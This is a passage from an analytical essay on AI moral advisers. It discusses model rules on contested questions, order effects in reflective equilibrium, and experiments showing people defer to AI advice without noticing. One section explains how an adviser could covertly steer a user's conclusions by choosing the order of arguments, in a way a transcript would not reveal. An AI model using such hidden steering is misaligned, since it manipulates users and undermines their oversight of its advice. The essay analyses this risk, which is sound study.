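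OpenAI has since updated the rules, clarifying in August how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). In October it reorganised the rules around five values, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. When a moral question has a good but unpopular answer, honesty might favour giving it, while respect for human agency might favour leaving the user to find it.

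Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a similar document. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company calls it the final authority on how Claude should behave and says all other training and instructions should be consistent with it. Fortune (2025) reports that, on political topics, Anthropic told Claude to avoid unsolicited opinions and persuasive rhetoric, use neutral terms, and pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a position so well that its supporters would take the description for their own.

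Anthropic also tested how evenly models treated opposing political requests. Fortune reported in November 2025 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

The scores depend on what counts as even-handed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the judgments of two AI graders. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one merely remarked that the issue was complex, or when one had better evidence and a clearer structure. Claude graded those pairs as failing. The test measures only whether two sides receive equal treatment, not whether a question deserves two sides, so a model that wrote equally good essays for and against slavery could score perfectly.

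The best argument for such rules is the number of people who use each model. A teacher who wrongly calls a moral question settled misleads a class, but a model could mislead hundreds of millions of people in the same direction. Reticence also limits a company's power. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same concern applies to a company that decides which moral answers its models give. Publishing the rules at least lets outsiders see and criticise the company's choices.

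But deciding which questions deserve two sides is itself a moral judgment. If a company had gone by public opinion in 1958, its model would have presented it as settled that interracial marriage was wrong. If a company goes by philosophers' opinions, its model would present it as nearly settled that early abortion is permissible, which many users would consider a political act. If it treats every political dispute as open, any large enough group can reopen a question by contesting it. OpenAI has run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules. Consulting the public makes the decision depend less on a few employees, but the public can also be wrong.

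*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a critique of the 2024 version, calls presenting both sides a crude solution and suggests that models instead separate factual claims from value judgments. This would help the digital-minds panel see which of its disagreements it could resolve with more facts. But some value judgments are as secure as most facts. An adviser that labelled "suffering is bad" as merely a value judgment would encourage the panel to treat it as a matter of taste.

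A company can't avoid making these judgments, but its model can make them easier to challenge. When the model calls a question settled, it could also report how many people agree, who they are and whether they reached their views independently, and give its own reasons for rejecting the remaining objections. A panel member who disagreed would then know what to dispute.

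## Order of presentation and reflective equilibrium

Two members of the digital-minds panel could hear the same arguments in the same words and still disagree because they heard them in a different order. A change in judgment caused by the order of presentation is called an order effect. Order effects could matter to the outcome of deliberation because reflective equilibrium, the method most philosophers use to work out their moral views, does not guarantee that people who hear arguments in different orders will eventually reach the same view.

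### How reflective equilibrium works

John Rawls described the method of reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person begins with her considered judgments, the moral judgments she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one of them, and she goes back and forth until all her principles and judgments fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

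Suppose a panel member thinks it is wrong to delete a digital mind that asks to continue, but fine to delete a paused copy. She tries the principle that nobody should end a mind that wants to continue. Then she learns that the copy also wanted to continue, until someone paused it. She can make the principle and her judgments consistent again by limiting the principle to minds that are running or by changing her view of the copy.

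In a 1979 paper, Norman Daniels developed Rawls's distinction between narrow and wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person only puts her existing judgments in order. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about matters such as psychology or personal identity. Daniels required these theories to have some independent support. If she believes a theory only because of the judgments her principle already explains, the theory adds nothing to the case for that principle.

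Reflective equilibrium is supposed to justify moral beliefs by showing that they support one another. Some philosophers also treat it as evidence of objective moral truth. Rawls was more cautious and described it as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose such truths. He doubted that anyone could consider every relevant principle and argument, so real people must consider only some of them, in some order. He also accepted that the "course of reflection itself" might affect which principles a person settles on. This is path dependence, which means that the result of a process depends on the steps taken as well as on what it started with.

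### Three claims in six orders

In one variant of the trolley problem, the only way to save the five people is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Many people find the following three claims plausible:

- **Switch:** Diverting the trolley is permissible.
- **Push:** Pushing the man is not permissible.
- **Same:** The two cases do not differ morally.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. Suppose someone considers them one at a time and rejects any that conflicts with what she has already accepted.

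| Order in which she meets the claims | What she accepts | What she therefore concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, Push, Same *or* Push, Switch, Same | Switch and Push | The cases differ morally |
| Switch, Same, Push *or* Same, Switch, Push | Switch and Same | Pushing the man is permissible |
| Push, Same, Switch *or* Same, Push, Switch | Push and Same | Diverting the trolley is wrong |

The six orders lead to only three coherent views, because the deliberator rejects whichever claim comes last. Philosophers take all three views seriously. Many utilitarians accept that pushing the man is permissible, Judith Jarvis Thomson eventually concluded that a bystander may not divert the trolley, and other philosophers have spent decades looking for the moral difference between the cases.

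A careful reasoner would not follow such a crude rule, since reflective equilibrium lets her give up a claim she accepted earlier. Suppose she scores each claim by how convincing she finds it, giving Push 8 points, Switch 7 and Same 6, and always drops the lowest. She then drops Same whatever the order. But people often become more attached to a claim once they have accepted it and reasoned from it. Suppose this adds three points to each of the first two claims she meets, and Push comes last. Switch now has 10 points, Same has 9 and Push still has 8, so she drops the claim she originally found most convincing. If the bonus is larger than two points, the gap between her strongest and weakest claims, the order again determines which claim she drops.

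### Order effects among philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of about the same size in professional philosophers, who know these cases well, as in other academics and people outside universities. They gave all three groups pairs of moral cases in varying order. Some pairs were trolley cases. Others compared harming someone with failing to help, or reckless people who caused a death with equally reckless people who were lucky.

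Among philosophers who read about pushing first, 73% rated pushing and diverting as equally good or bad, compared with 54% of those who read about diverting first. The philosophers later gave their opinion of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. Many philosophers use this doctrine to explain why pushing is worse than diverting. Only 46% of those who read about pushing first endorsed it, compared with 62% of those who read about diverting first. The order of the two examples apparently changed their judgments, and they then chose a principle to match.

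The follow-up experiment gave expertise a better chance to help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated diverting the trolley and either pushing a man or dropping him through a trapdoor, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting the trolley averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, an effect of *d* = 0.62. The rating for pushing moved much less, from 5.5 to 5.2.

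| Who rated the two cases as equal | Diverting first | Diverting second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who compared diverting with pushing | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who compared diverting with the trapdoor | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors who specialise in ethics (both comparisons) | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers (both comparisons) | 42% | 52% |

The larger shift among ethicists could be due to chance, because there were only 99 of them. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no kind of expertise that reduced the order effect. Philosophers who knew the trolley problem, called themselves experts on it, or said they already had a stable opinion shifted as much as the rest. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of all participants to think about arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, then made them wait 15 seconds. These participants took about twice as long over the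 trolley cases, but the order effects were no smaller.

The same experiment included versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the question mentioned how many people would die, and 32% did when it mentioned how many would be saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the other academics. When participants then saw a similar problem with the opposite wording, their answers moved closer to an even split, which suggests that some of them tried to stay consistent with their first answer.

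The effect on principles did not reappear. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after starting with diverting, and 62% after starting with the other case. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether the first result was due to chance. However, the choice of cases did affect endorsement of one principle. Of philosophers who had read about the trapdoor, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them at a distance, compared with 22% of those who had read about pushing. There is good evidence that order changes judgments about cases, but mixed evidence that it changes principles.

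Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results and still suspect that some level of expertise would protect people from order effects. They would not expect Thomson to change her answer with the order of the cases. Their participants also spent only minutes on the questions, whereas philosophers spend years on a theory.

### Moving by small steps from a hard case

Some sequences have much larger effects. In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) asked 50 people at a German university about five ways to save three railway workers at the cost of one life. The cases ran in small steps from pushing a stranger off a bridge to switching the train onto another track. Half the participants began with pushing and half with switching, and all rated from 1 to 6 whether the agent should act. A separate group of students had rated each case alone.

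| | Rated alone | Sequence starting with switching | Sequence starting with pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating for pushing | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Average rating for switching | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |
| Share opposed to switching | 15% | 32% | 68% |

Most people approved of switching the train if they considered it first, but most opposed it if they considered pushing first. At those rates, a panel of forty would have about 13 opponents of switching if it considered switching first and about 27 if it considered pushing first. Opinions of pushing did not depend on the order.

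The effect is lopsided because disapproval carried over to later cases more often than approval did. Of the 20 people who began by opposing pushing, 17 still opposed the action when they got to switching. Of the 17 who began by approving of switching, 11 no longer approved of the action when they got to pushing. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a need to justify a prohibition but not a permission. Someone who has just forbidden pushing may have thought of a rule such as "never kill an innocent person", which also forbids switching.

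The small steps between cases may also have mattered, because when each case closely resembles the last, a person has no obvious place to stop applying the rule. Wiegmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used only the two extreme cases. Presenting the pushing case first reduced approval of diverting from 94% to 78%, still a large majority. But nobody in the five-case experiment went directly from pushing to diverting, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

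### When order should not matter

Some order effects are not errors. Someone who judges diverting the trolley before she has thought about pushing a person in front of it has less to go on than someone who judges it afterwards, so their answers could reasonably differ. But a difference that remains after both have considered everything would be hard to defend.

Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities, never produces such a difference. A person multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, and the product is the same in any order. This is true even if the pieces of evidence overlap. If A and B are two pieces of evidence and H is the claim in question, then

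P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | A and H) = P(B | H) × P(A | B and H).

Whichever piece comes second counts for less if the first has already conveyed part of it, but the total stays the same.

By this standard, some of the shift among Wiegmann and colleagues' participants could be ordinary learning, since many may have met the cases for the first time and the computer did not let them go back and change a rating. Learning is a weaker excuse for the philosophers in the 2015 experiment, 77% of whom already knew the trolley problem. The order of the questions gave those philosophers no new information, yet it affected their answers as much as it affected the answers of those who did not know the problem.

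People often learn things they cannot be certain of, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for this. Suppose an experience changes someone's probability for a claim E to some new value q, without making her sure. Her new probability for any other claim H is then

P(H | E) × q + P(H | not E) × (1 − q).

The order of evidence can change the result because q, a person's probability after an update, reflects what she believed before as well as what she has just learned. Suppose a panel member starts at 50% on whether a system is in distress. From there, a conversation with the system would raise her to 80%, and a demonstration that developers can train any system to talk that way would lower her to 30%. If she uses these same figures whatever she has already seen, she ends at 30% when the demonstration comes last and at 80% when the conversation does, so an adviser that sets the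 order also determines her conclusion.

Hartry Field's 1978 repair was to describe each experience by how much it changes the odds. Going from 50% to 80% multiplies them by 4, and going from 50% to 30% multiplies them by 3/7. Together, in either order, these changes turn odds of 1:1 into 12:7, or about 63%. Daniel Garber objected that repeating the same experience would keep changing the odds. If a conversation multiplies her odds by 4 every time she reads it, five readings take her from 50% to 99.9%, although she has learned nothing since the first. She has to notice the repetition and discount it, which is hard when an adviser keeps making the same point in different words.

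An adviser that asks "How sure are you now?" after each argument encourages people to anchor on their latest figure. Asking how strong each argument is would be safer. Even then, the Bayesian guarantee that order doesn't matter applies only to people who started with a probability for every relevant claim. The panel will face questions that none of its members has considered, and probability theory has no settled rule for these.

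### Computer models of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers argued for decades about whether reflective equilibrium leads to a single end point, but they had no precise version of the method to examine until *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) provided one. Its simulated reasoner has a set of commitments, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. A formula scores each combination of the two on how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how much the theory implies relative to its number of principles, and how faithful the commitments remain to the original ones. The reasoner picks the theory that scores best with its current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats until nothing changes.

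Beisbart and colleagues proved that this process always stops, because there are finitely many combinations and the score never falls. The forum comment *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* raises the possibility that a real person's conclusions would keep changing indefinitely as she reviews old arguments. The proof does not rule this out, because it assumes a fixed list of sentences, and an adviser can always bring up another one.

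One example from Beisbart and colleagues has two equally good end points. The reasoner starts with five judgments, numbered 1 to 5. One principle implies judgments 1, 2 and 3 and contradicts 4. A rival principle implies 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts 2. The two principles are incompatible and score the same, so the program chooses between them at random. When the researchers reversed judgment 4 at the start, the tie disappeared and the program chose the first principle. An adviser that changed a person's mind about one case out of five could thus decide which general principle she adopts.

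Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran the model on 26,000 randomly generated problems. In 13,621 of them, it reached at least one full equilibrium, with the best possible score and a perfect fit between theory and commitments. In 10,440 of those (77%), it reached only one. Among 2,444 pairs of reasoners with different starting commitments in which each reasoner reached only one equilibrium, only 648 (27%) reached the same one.

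Reflection brought views closer together. Only 7% of paired starting positions were compatible, compared with 31% of the paired results. In another set of simulations, each using 2,186 starting points, a typical problem had only 22 equilibria. This partly answers the charge that the method can justify anything. But in every problem, each sentence was accepted in at least one equilibrium and denied in another.

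The 77% figure probably overstates how safe people are from an adviser that controls the order of arguments. At each step, the simulated reasoner compares every possible theory or every possible set of commitments at once, so it never processes arguments one by one. The model's only path dependence comes from random choices between tied options. Freivogel also expects more end points in real cases, which can involve over a hundred sentences, while the simulations used seven.

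*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) tests versions of the model that change only one sentence at a time, which is closer to how people think. These versions became worse at finding the best available state as the number of sentences grew. A reasoner that moves in small steps can get stuck in a position that no single change would improve, even though a larger change would. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a different model, in which every individual is certain to reach equilibrium, but communities still rarely converged on a small number of equilibria.

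### Whether more reflection removes the effect

Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium reply that it can correct for order effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the psychology of order effects is one of the background theories a person should take into account, and that she can compensate for these effects once she knows about them. But compensating is difficult. Knowing about framing effects did not protect the philosophers in the 2015 experiment from them. And a person who learns that she opposed diverting the trolley because she read about pushing first still doesn't know which order gives the better answer.

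Still, nobody has tested how the order of arguments affects people over years of wide reflection. There is reason to hope its influence would fade, because the first few arguments would be a tiny share of the thousands a person might eventually hear. But it could last if her early conclusions affect which arguments she hears later.

A standard example from probability theory shows the difference. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn containing one red ball and one blue ball, putting it back each time. Over thousands of draws, about half will be red, whatever the first few were. Now suppose she also adds another ball of the same colour after each draw. The share of red balls still eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the first ball drawn is red, there is a 75% chance that red ends up in the majority. If the first three are red, the chance is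 94%, however long she continues.

Moral reflection resembles the second urn if accepting an argument leads people to look for more like it. A panel member who decides early that suffering is what matters will ask her adviser about suffering, and the answers will lead her to ask more about it. Long reflection would then make her view stable, but it would still depend on where the adviser began.

She could instead repeat the process in a different order. If she reaches the same view again, she has some reason to trust it, and if she doesn't, she has learned that the order mattered. But she can't forget what she already believes. Someone who never drops a claim she has accepted, and who has concluded that pushing the man is permissible, will reject the opposite claim every time she returns to it. It would be cleaner to compare different people who consider the claims in different orders.

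The philosopher T. M. Scanlon recommends that people who have reached conflicting equilibria trace where their reasoning diverged, whether in their first judgments, in a later adjustment or in the principles they considered, and ask who made the better decision at that point. This could expose an adviser's influence if both people kept a record of the order in which they considered things. But they would be judging the old decision by their present views, which are partly a product of it.

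### Whether several end points can be equally good

It may be harmless for reflection to have more than one possible result. Scanlon argues that two people who have reasoned equally well and reached different equilibria may both be justified, and that this is pluralism, not the relativist idea that anything goes. Freivogel draws a similar conclusion from the simulations.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath think this makes reflective equilibrium too weak to justify beliefs. They imagine someone whose considered judgments include that killing people at random is morally required. If this person is confident, calm and well informed about the facts, the judgment counts as considered under the usual rules, and careful adjustment might produce a coherent set of beliefs built around it. Few people would call those beliefs justified. Defenders answer that wide reflection would probably remove such a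 judgment, and that any method gives bad results for someone who won't give up a bad premise, as scientific procedure does for a committed creationist. This is a fair defence of the method, but it implies that coherence is not enough by itself, so an adviser that has helped someone reach a perfectly coherent view may still have led her to a bad one.

Kelly and McGrath granted, for the sake of argument, that one person with one starting point would always reach the same equilibrium. That assumption failed in 23% of the cases where Freivogel's model reached a full equilibrium. If it also fails for people, that is a problem for the view that a person's values are defined by where her reflection would lead. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this view "idealizing subjectivism", because it holds that an idealized version of the person determines what she should value.

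In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) had leaned towards the theory that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of them would value, but came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard. Hearing arguments in different orders could produce idealized versions of the same person who disagree, and the person would already need some values to decide which version counts. Carlsmith also objects to passively waiting to find out what an ideal self would think. People can decide how much authority to give different processes of reflection, and in doing so they partly create their own values.

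On this view, an adviser can't excuse its choice of order by saying that the panel member would have reached the same conclusion anyway. She could have reached several conclusions, and even if all of them are equally justified, pluralism doesn't entitle the adviser to choose among them.

### What an adviser gains by choosing the order

Someone who follows the simple rule in the trolley example and meets the three claims in random order has a one-in-three chance of reaching each of the three views. An adviser that chooses which claim comes last can guarantee any of these views. If the person follows the rule only half the time, and otherwise reconsiders all three claims and drops one at random, the adviser can still raise the chance of its preferred view to two in three. Ten unrelated conflicts of this kind would have 3¹⁰ (59,049) possible combinations of answers, and an adviser that set the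 order in each could steer towards any of them.

The order in which an adviser presents moral claims can change the user's opinions, whereas the order of a group's votes can change the outcome without changing any member's opinion. It is also harder to detect than selective disclosure, because the adviser mentions every claim and states each one fairly. A transcript would show the adviser patiently asking questions and the user answering each one herself.

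Wiegmann and colleagues' results suggest that the method works better for extending prohibitions to new cases than for extending permissions. An adviser that wanted strict limits on deleting digital minds could begin with a mind that begs to keep running, then move by small steps to a backup that nobody has ever run. An adviser that wanted looser rules could start with the backup to keep disapproval from carrying over to it, but the panel would probably still object when it reached the mind that begs. As with agenda-setting, users can regain some control by asking their own questions.

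The adviser in the trolley example succeeds only because its user commits to two claims before learning that a third conflicts with them. It could instead present all three together, point out the conflict, and have her choose which to give up. She might still favour whichever she read first, but she would at least know she was making a choice. Presenting the claims together protects her only from conflicts that someone has already identified, and on new questions about digital minds the adviser may be the first to identify them.

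## Why people defer to AI advice

The order in which an adviser presents arguments can only affect someone who follows them. A busy panel member might skip the arguments and ask the adviser for its conclusion. If she accepts that conclusion because the adviser gave it, rather than because she has seen the reasons for it, she is deferring.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) uses two examples to distinguish trusting an adviser from being persuaded by a reason. Someone who hears from a physicist that matter has more than four phases believes it because the physicist seems to know. Someone whose friend points out that a heavy mountain bike would be slow on a flat, paved ride to work can see the point for himself, even if he doesn't think much of the friend's judgment. People often do both, giving some weight to the reason and some to the friend.

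### Why moral deference seems worse

People often defer to others about facts, and few object, but it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a priest or an ethics professor said so. The philosopher Alison Hills explains this in terms of moral understanding, which includes being able to say why an act is wrong and to work out what follows for other cases. A panel member who supports protecting digital minds only because her adviser does may be right, but she won't know what to think about a paused copy of one until she asks again. Landes and colleagues list other objections, including that deference limits moral growth and is inauthentic.

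Sarah McGrath treats the oddness of moral deference as a puzzle for moral realists. If there are moral facts, some people presumably know more of them than others, and deferring to those people should be as sensible as consulting a doctor. One possible explanation is that nobody can independently check who the moral experts are. People can check a rain forecast against the next day's weather, but they can assess a moral adviser only by their own moral judgment. Humans who grade AI philosophers face the same difficulty.

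David Enoch defends deferring to other people's moral judgment. Suppose you tend to support your country's wars when they begin and later conclude that they were unjust, while a friend has usually seen this from the start. When the next war begins, Enoch thinks you should trust your friend's judgment over your own, because relying on yourself makes you more likely to wrong other people. On his view, moral understanding is valuable, but you shouldn't put others at greater risk to gain it.

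### Three experiments on moral advice

Landes and colleagues used everyday dilemmas to test how people respond to moral advice. In one, someone promises to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 for it online. In the first study, 189 people in the UK read four sentences of advice for each of six dilemmas, and the advice recommended either the selfish or the altruistic option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants read that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants then marked their own answers on a 100-point scale.

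Participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Whether the advice was attributed to a philosopher or to ChatGPT made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic.

A study of this size could have missed a difference of several points, but other studies found similar results. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) reports four studies that found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advisers. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's advice had much the same effect as an expert's. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more likely to follow advice from either source, while trust in AI was unrelated to how much the advice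 influenced them.

In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried out a system called AdviceAI, and then answered the dilemma again after reading its advice. AdviceAI was really GPT-4o, and for some participants the researchers had told it to give useless answers. It advised one person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. Everyone then read competent advice about the original dilemma. The researchers' statistical model implies these average shifts:

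| How AdviceAI had behaved earlier | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful answers | 6 points more altruistic | 18 points more selfish |
| Useless answers | 11 points more altruistic | 18 points more selfish |

Participants who had seen the useless answers trusted the system much less but followed its next advice about as much as the others did. The shifts are probably larger than usual, because Landes and colleagues picked two dilemmas on which the advice had worked in the first study.

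These results could mean that people judged the reasons on their merits, since a reason can be good even when it comes from a poor adviser. The third study tested this with 663 people, using only selfish advice. One group read the usual reasons. Another read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make it equally long. A third read absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for $200.

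The recommendation alone moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. The averages imply a shift of roughly 10 points when it came with good reasons, but the difference was not significant. Landes and colleagues designed the study to detect a difference of about 8 points in people's final answers, so it may have missed a small benefit from good reasons. But they cite an independent 2026 experiment with a trolley-style dilemma in which adding a short justification to ChatGPT's advice also made no difference. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from the selfish option, a result that Landes and colleagues had not predicted and treat with caution.

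### Whether people check the arguments

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to one piece of advice at a time, as long as it "seems good enough". They compare this to glancing over computer code to see whether it is worth trying. If so, people check an adviser's arguments mainly for signs that something has gone badly wrong. They would catch an absurd claim, such as that laptops are sentient, but would miss it if an adviser left out half the considerations or ordered them to favor one conclusion, because nothing in the advice would look absurd.

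A more hopeful reading is that participants already knew most of what the good reasons covered. Anyone can see the appeal of an extra $100, so all they learned from the advice was which side the adviser took. Other experiments suggest that content matters more than it did here. In Wolff's studies, when an AI and a human gave conflicting advice, participants went by the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed. And in Costello and colleagues' experiments, instructing the AI to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, which is hard to explain if people followed whichever side it took regardless of its arguments.

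Arguments about digital minds would be new to most panel members, so they might attend to the reasons more closely than people do with a laptop sale. But they might also feel less able to judge those reasons and rely on the adviser's recommendation instead. One precaution is to ask the adviser for considerations without a verdict. The adviser could still slant the list, but members would have no stated conclusion to adopt.

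### Influence that people don't notice

People can defer without realizing it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, studied this in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They asked ChatGPT several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. Each of their American participants read one of these answers and then judged one of two ways to save five people from a runaway trolley, either diverting it toward one person or pushing a man in front of it.

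The advice changed judgments in both cases, and in the pushing case it reversed the majority view. Telling participants that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it. The judgments they said they would have made still leaned towards the advice they had read. Because the advice was assigned at random, these answers should have matched across groups if participants had been right about themselves. Only 67% thought other participants would have made the same judgment without advice.

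As planned, Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. The effect may be weaker among people who read less carefully. But participants in Landes and colleagues' third study also mostly reported that the AI had not affected their answers. Asking panel members therefore won't show how much their adviser has influenced them.

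### Arguing less with an AI

People also seem to resist persuasion less when they believe they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner who took the opposite view. Some believed the partner was a chatbot and others believed it was a person, but a language model wrote every reply. Those who thought they were talking to an AI used words such as "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own position, and changed their minds more.

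Tomaino proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little chance of changing an AI's. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable, and many explained that its position was effectively fixed or that it could not really hold an opinion. So they argued less, and arguing usually leads people to think of more reasons for what they already believe. Participants argued more, and the AI lost some of its advantage, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or asked them to try to persuade their partner. The AI also lost its advantage when participants received a message they could not answer.

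That last result may explain why both Landes and colleagues and Krügel and colleagues found AI and human advice equally influential, since their participants read advice without arguing with the adviser. But the evidence from conversations is mixed. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study in which talking to an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs whether or not people knew it was an AI. In a debate experiment described by Reason, people agreed more with their opponent when they believed it was an AI, and the researchers suggest this is because losing to a machine hurts the ego less. However, participants had to guess what their opponent was, and how the debate went may have influenced their guess.

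A panel could tell its members to argue with the adviser and try to change its advice. This would probably make them harder to steer away from sound judgments, but it would also make their mistakes harder to correct, because they would think of more reasons for their false beliefs.

### Why some warnings work and others don't

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether warnings make people defer less. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was told to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read this along with evidence that Sam Altman,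 the head of OpenAI, supported that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter warning and by 0.86 after the longer one, which reduced the AI's effect by 28%. The longer warning also lowered the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. In the transcripts, participants who got this warning wrote more and argued more. So the warning made people push back, much as Tomaino's account would predict, but most of the AI's effect remained.

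Warnings did not reduce the influence of biased writing assistants, which suggest words as people type. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and the assistant's slant affected what they wrote and the views they gave in a survey afterwards (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). A larger project by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others, published in 2026, covered issues including the death penalty and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the researchers warned people about the bias before or after they wrote, "and nothing helped". Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that this surprised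 Williams-Ceci, because warnings and debriefings can protect people from misinformation.

The content of the warnings may explain part of the difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and are not definitive sources, but it had no detectable effect. People became more resistant only when the researchers warned them that the AI was biased against their own party.

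The activity was different too. In the conversations, ChatGPT stated an opposing view and the participant had to reply, so a suspicious person had something to argue with, whereas a writing assistant supplies the next words of the user's own answer. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports the researchers' explanation that users in effect write the biased view themselves, which can change their attitudes. This can't be the whole explanation, because Scientific American reports that people who used none of the suggested text also shifted.

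*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another possibility. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant suggested. A warning to distrust those suggestions does not supply the ideas the assistant left out. Researchers could test whether the wording of the warning or the activity matters more by giving the partisan warning to users of a biased writing assistant.

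Warning people about an AI adviser can do harm if the adviser is right. The arguments in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study were accurate, so participants who resisted them corrected fewer of their mistakes. The warnings were also selective. Republicans read about Altman's donation to Joe Biden's re-election campaign, and Democrats read about his donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Both donations were real, and a campaigner could use the same method to get a panel to ignore a sound adviser.

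### When deference is reasonable

Enoch's case for deference is strongest when a mistake would hurt other people, there is little time to think, and the adviser is known to judge such questions better. Landes and colleagues mention a proposal to limit AI moral advisers to fields with agreed ethical guidelines, such as medicine, where others can check the advice against them. The long reflection is very different because it allows plenty of time and its purpose is for people to work out what they value.

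Deference also requires some reason to think the adviser judges well. An AI adviser has often earned its reputation on questions with checkable answers, such as questions about tax or programming. Suppose a panel member considers three kinds of adviser equally likely: good at both factual and moral questions, good only at factual ones, and good at neither. A long run of correct factual answers all but rules out the last kind, which raises the probability that the adviser is good at moral questions from one in three to one in two. Further correct factual answers don't raise it any higher, because both remaining kinds of adviser would give them. If she thinks the two abilities usually go together, she should start out more confident that the adviser has both, and she will end up more confident too.

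An adviser's record of getting facts right is a much stronger reason to defer to it on the factual parts of a moral question than on the moral parts. A member of a deliberating group could reasonably defer to the adviser on whether developers can train an AI system to say it has feelings, and still judge for herself how to weigh possible suffering against legal confusion.

The friend in Enoch's example earned trust on moral questions directly, by holding views that the other person later came to share. An AI adviser could earn trust the same way, but only if the person came to share its views without its help. Someone who consults an adviser every day for ten years and always ends up agreeing with it may have found one with excellent judgment, or the adviser may have steered her each time.

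She could test this by having the adviser record its verdicts on a set of moral questions, answering them herself without its help, and then comparing the answers. Agreement wouldn't prove that either was right, but the adviser would not have caused it during the test. She would also have to let the result affect how much she defers. The people who had watched AdviceAI recommend interpretive dance did not let that affect how much they deferred.

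## How much AI conversations change political views

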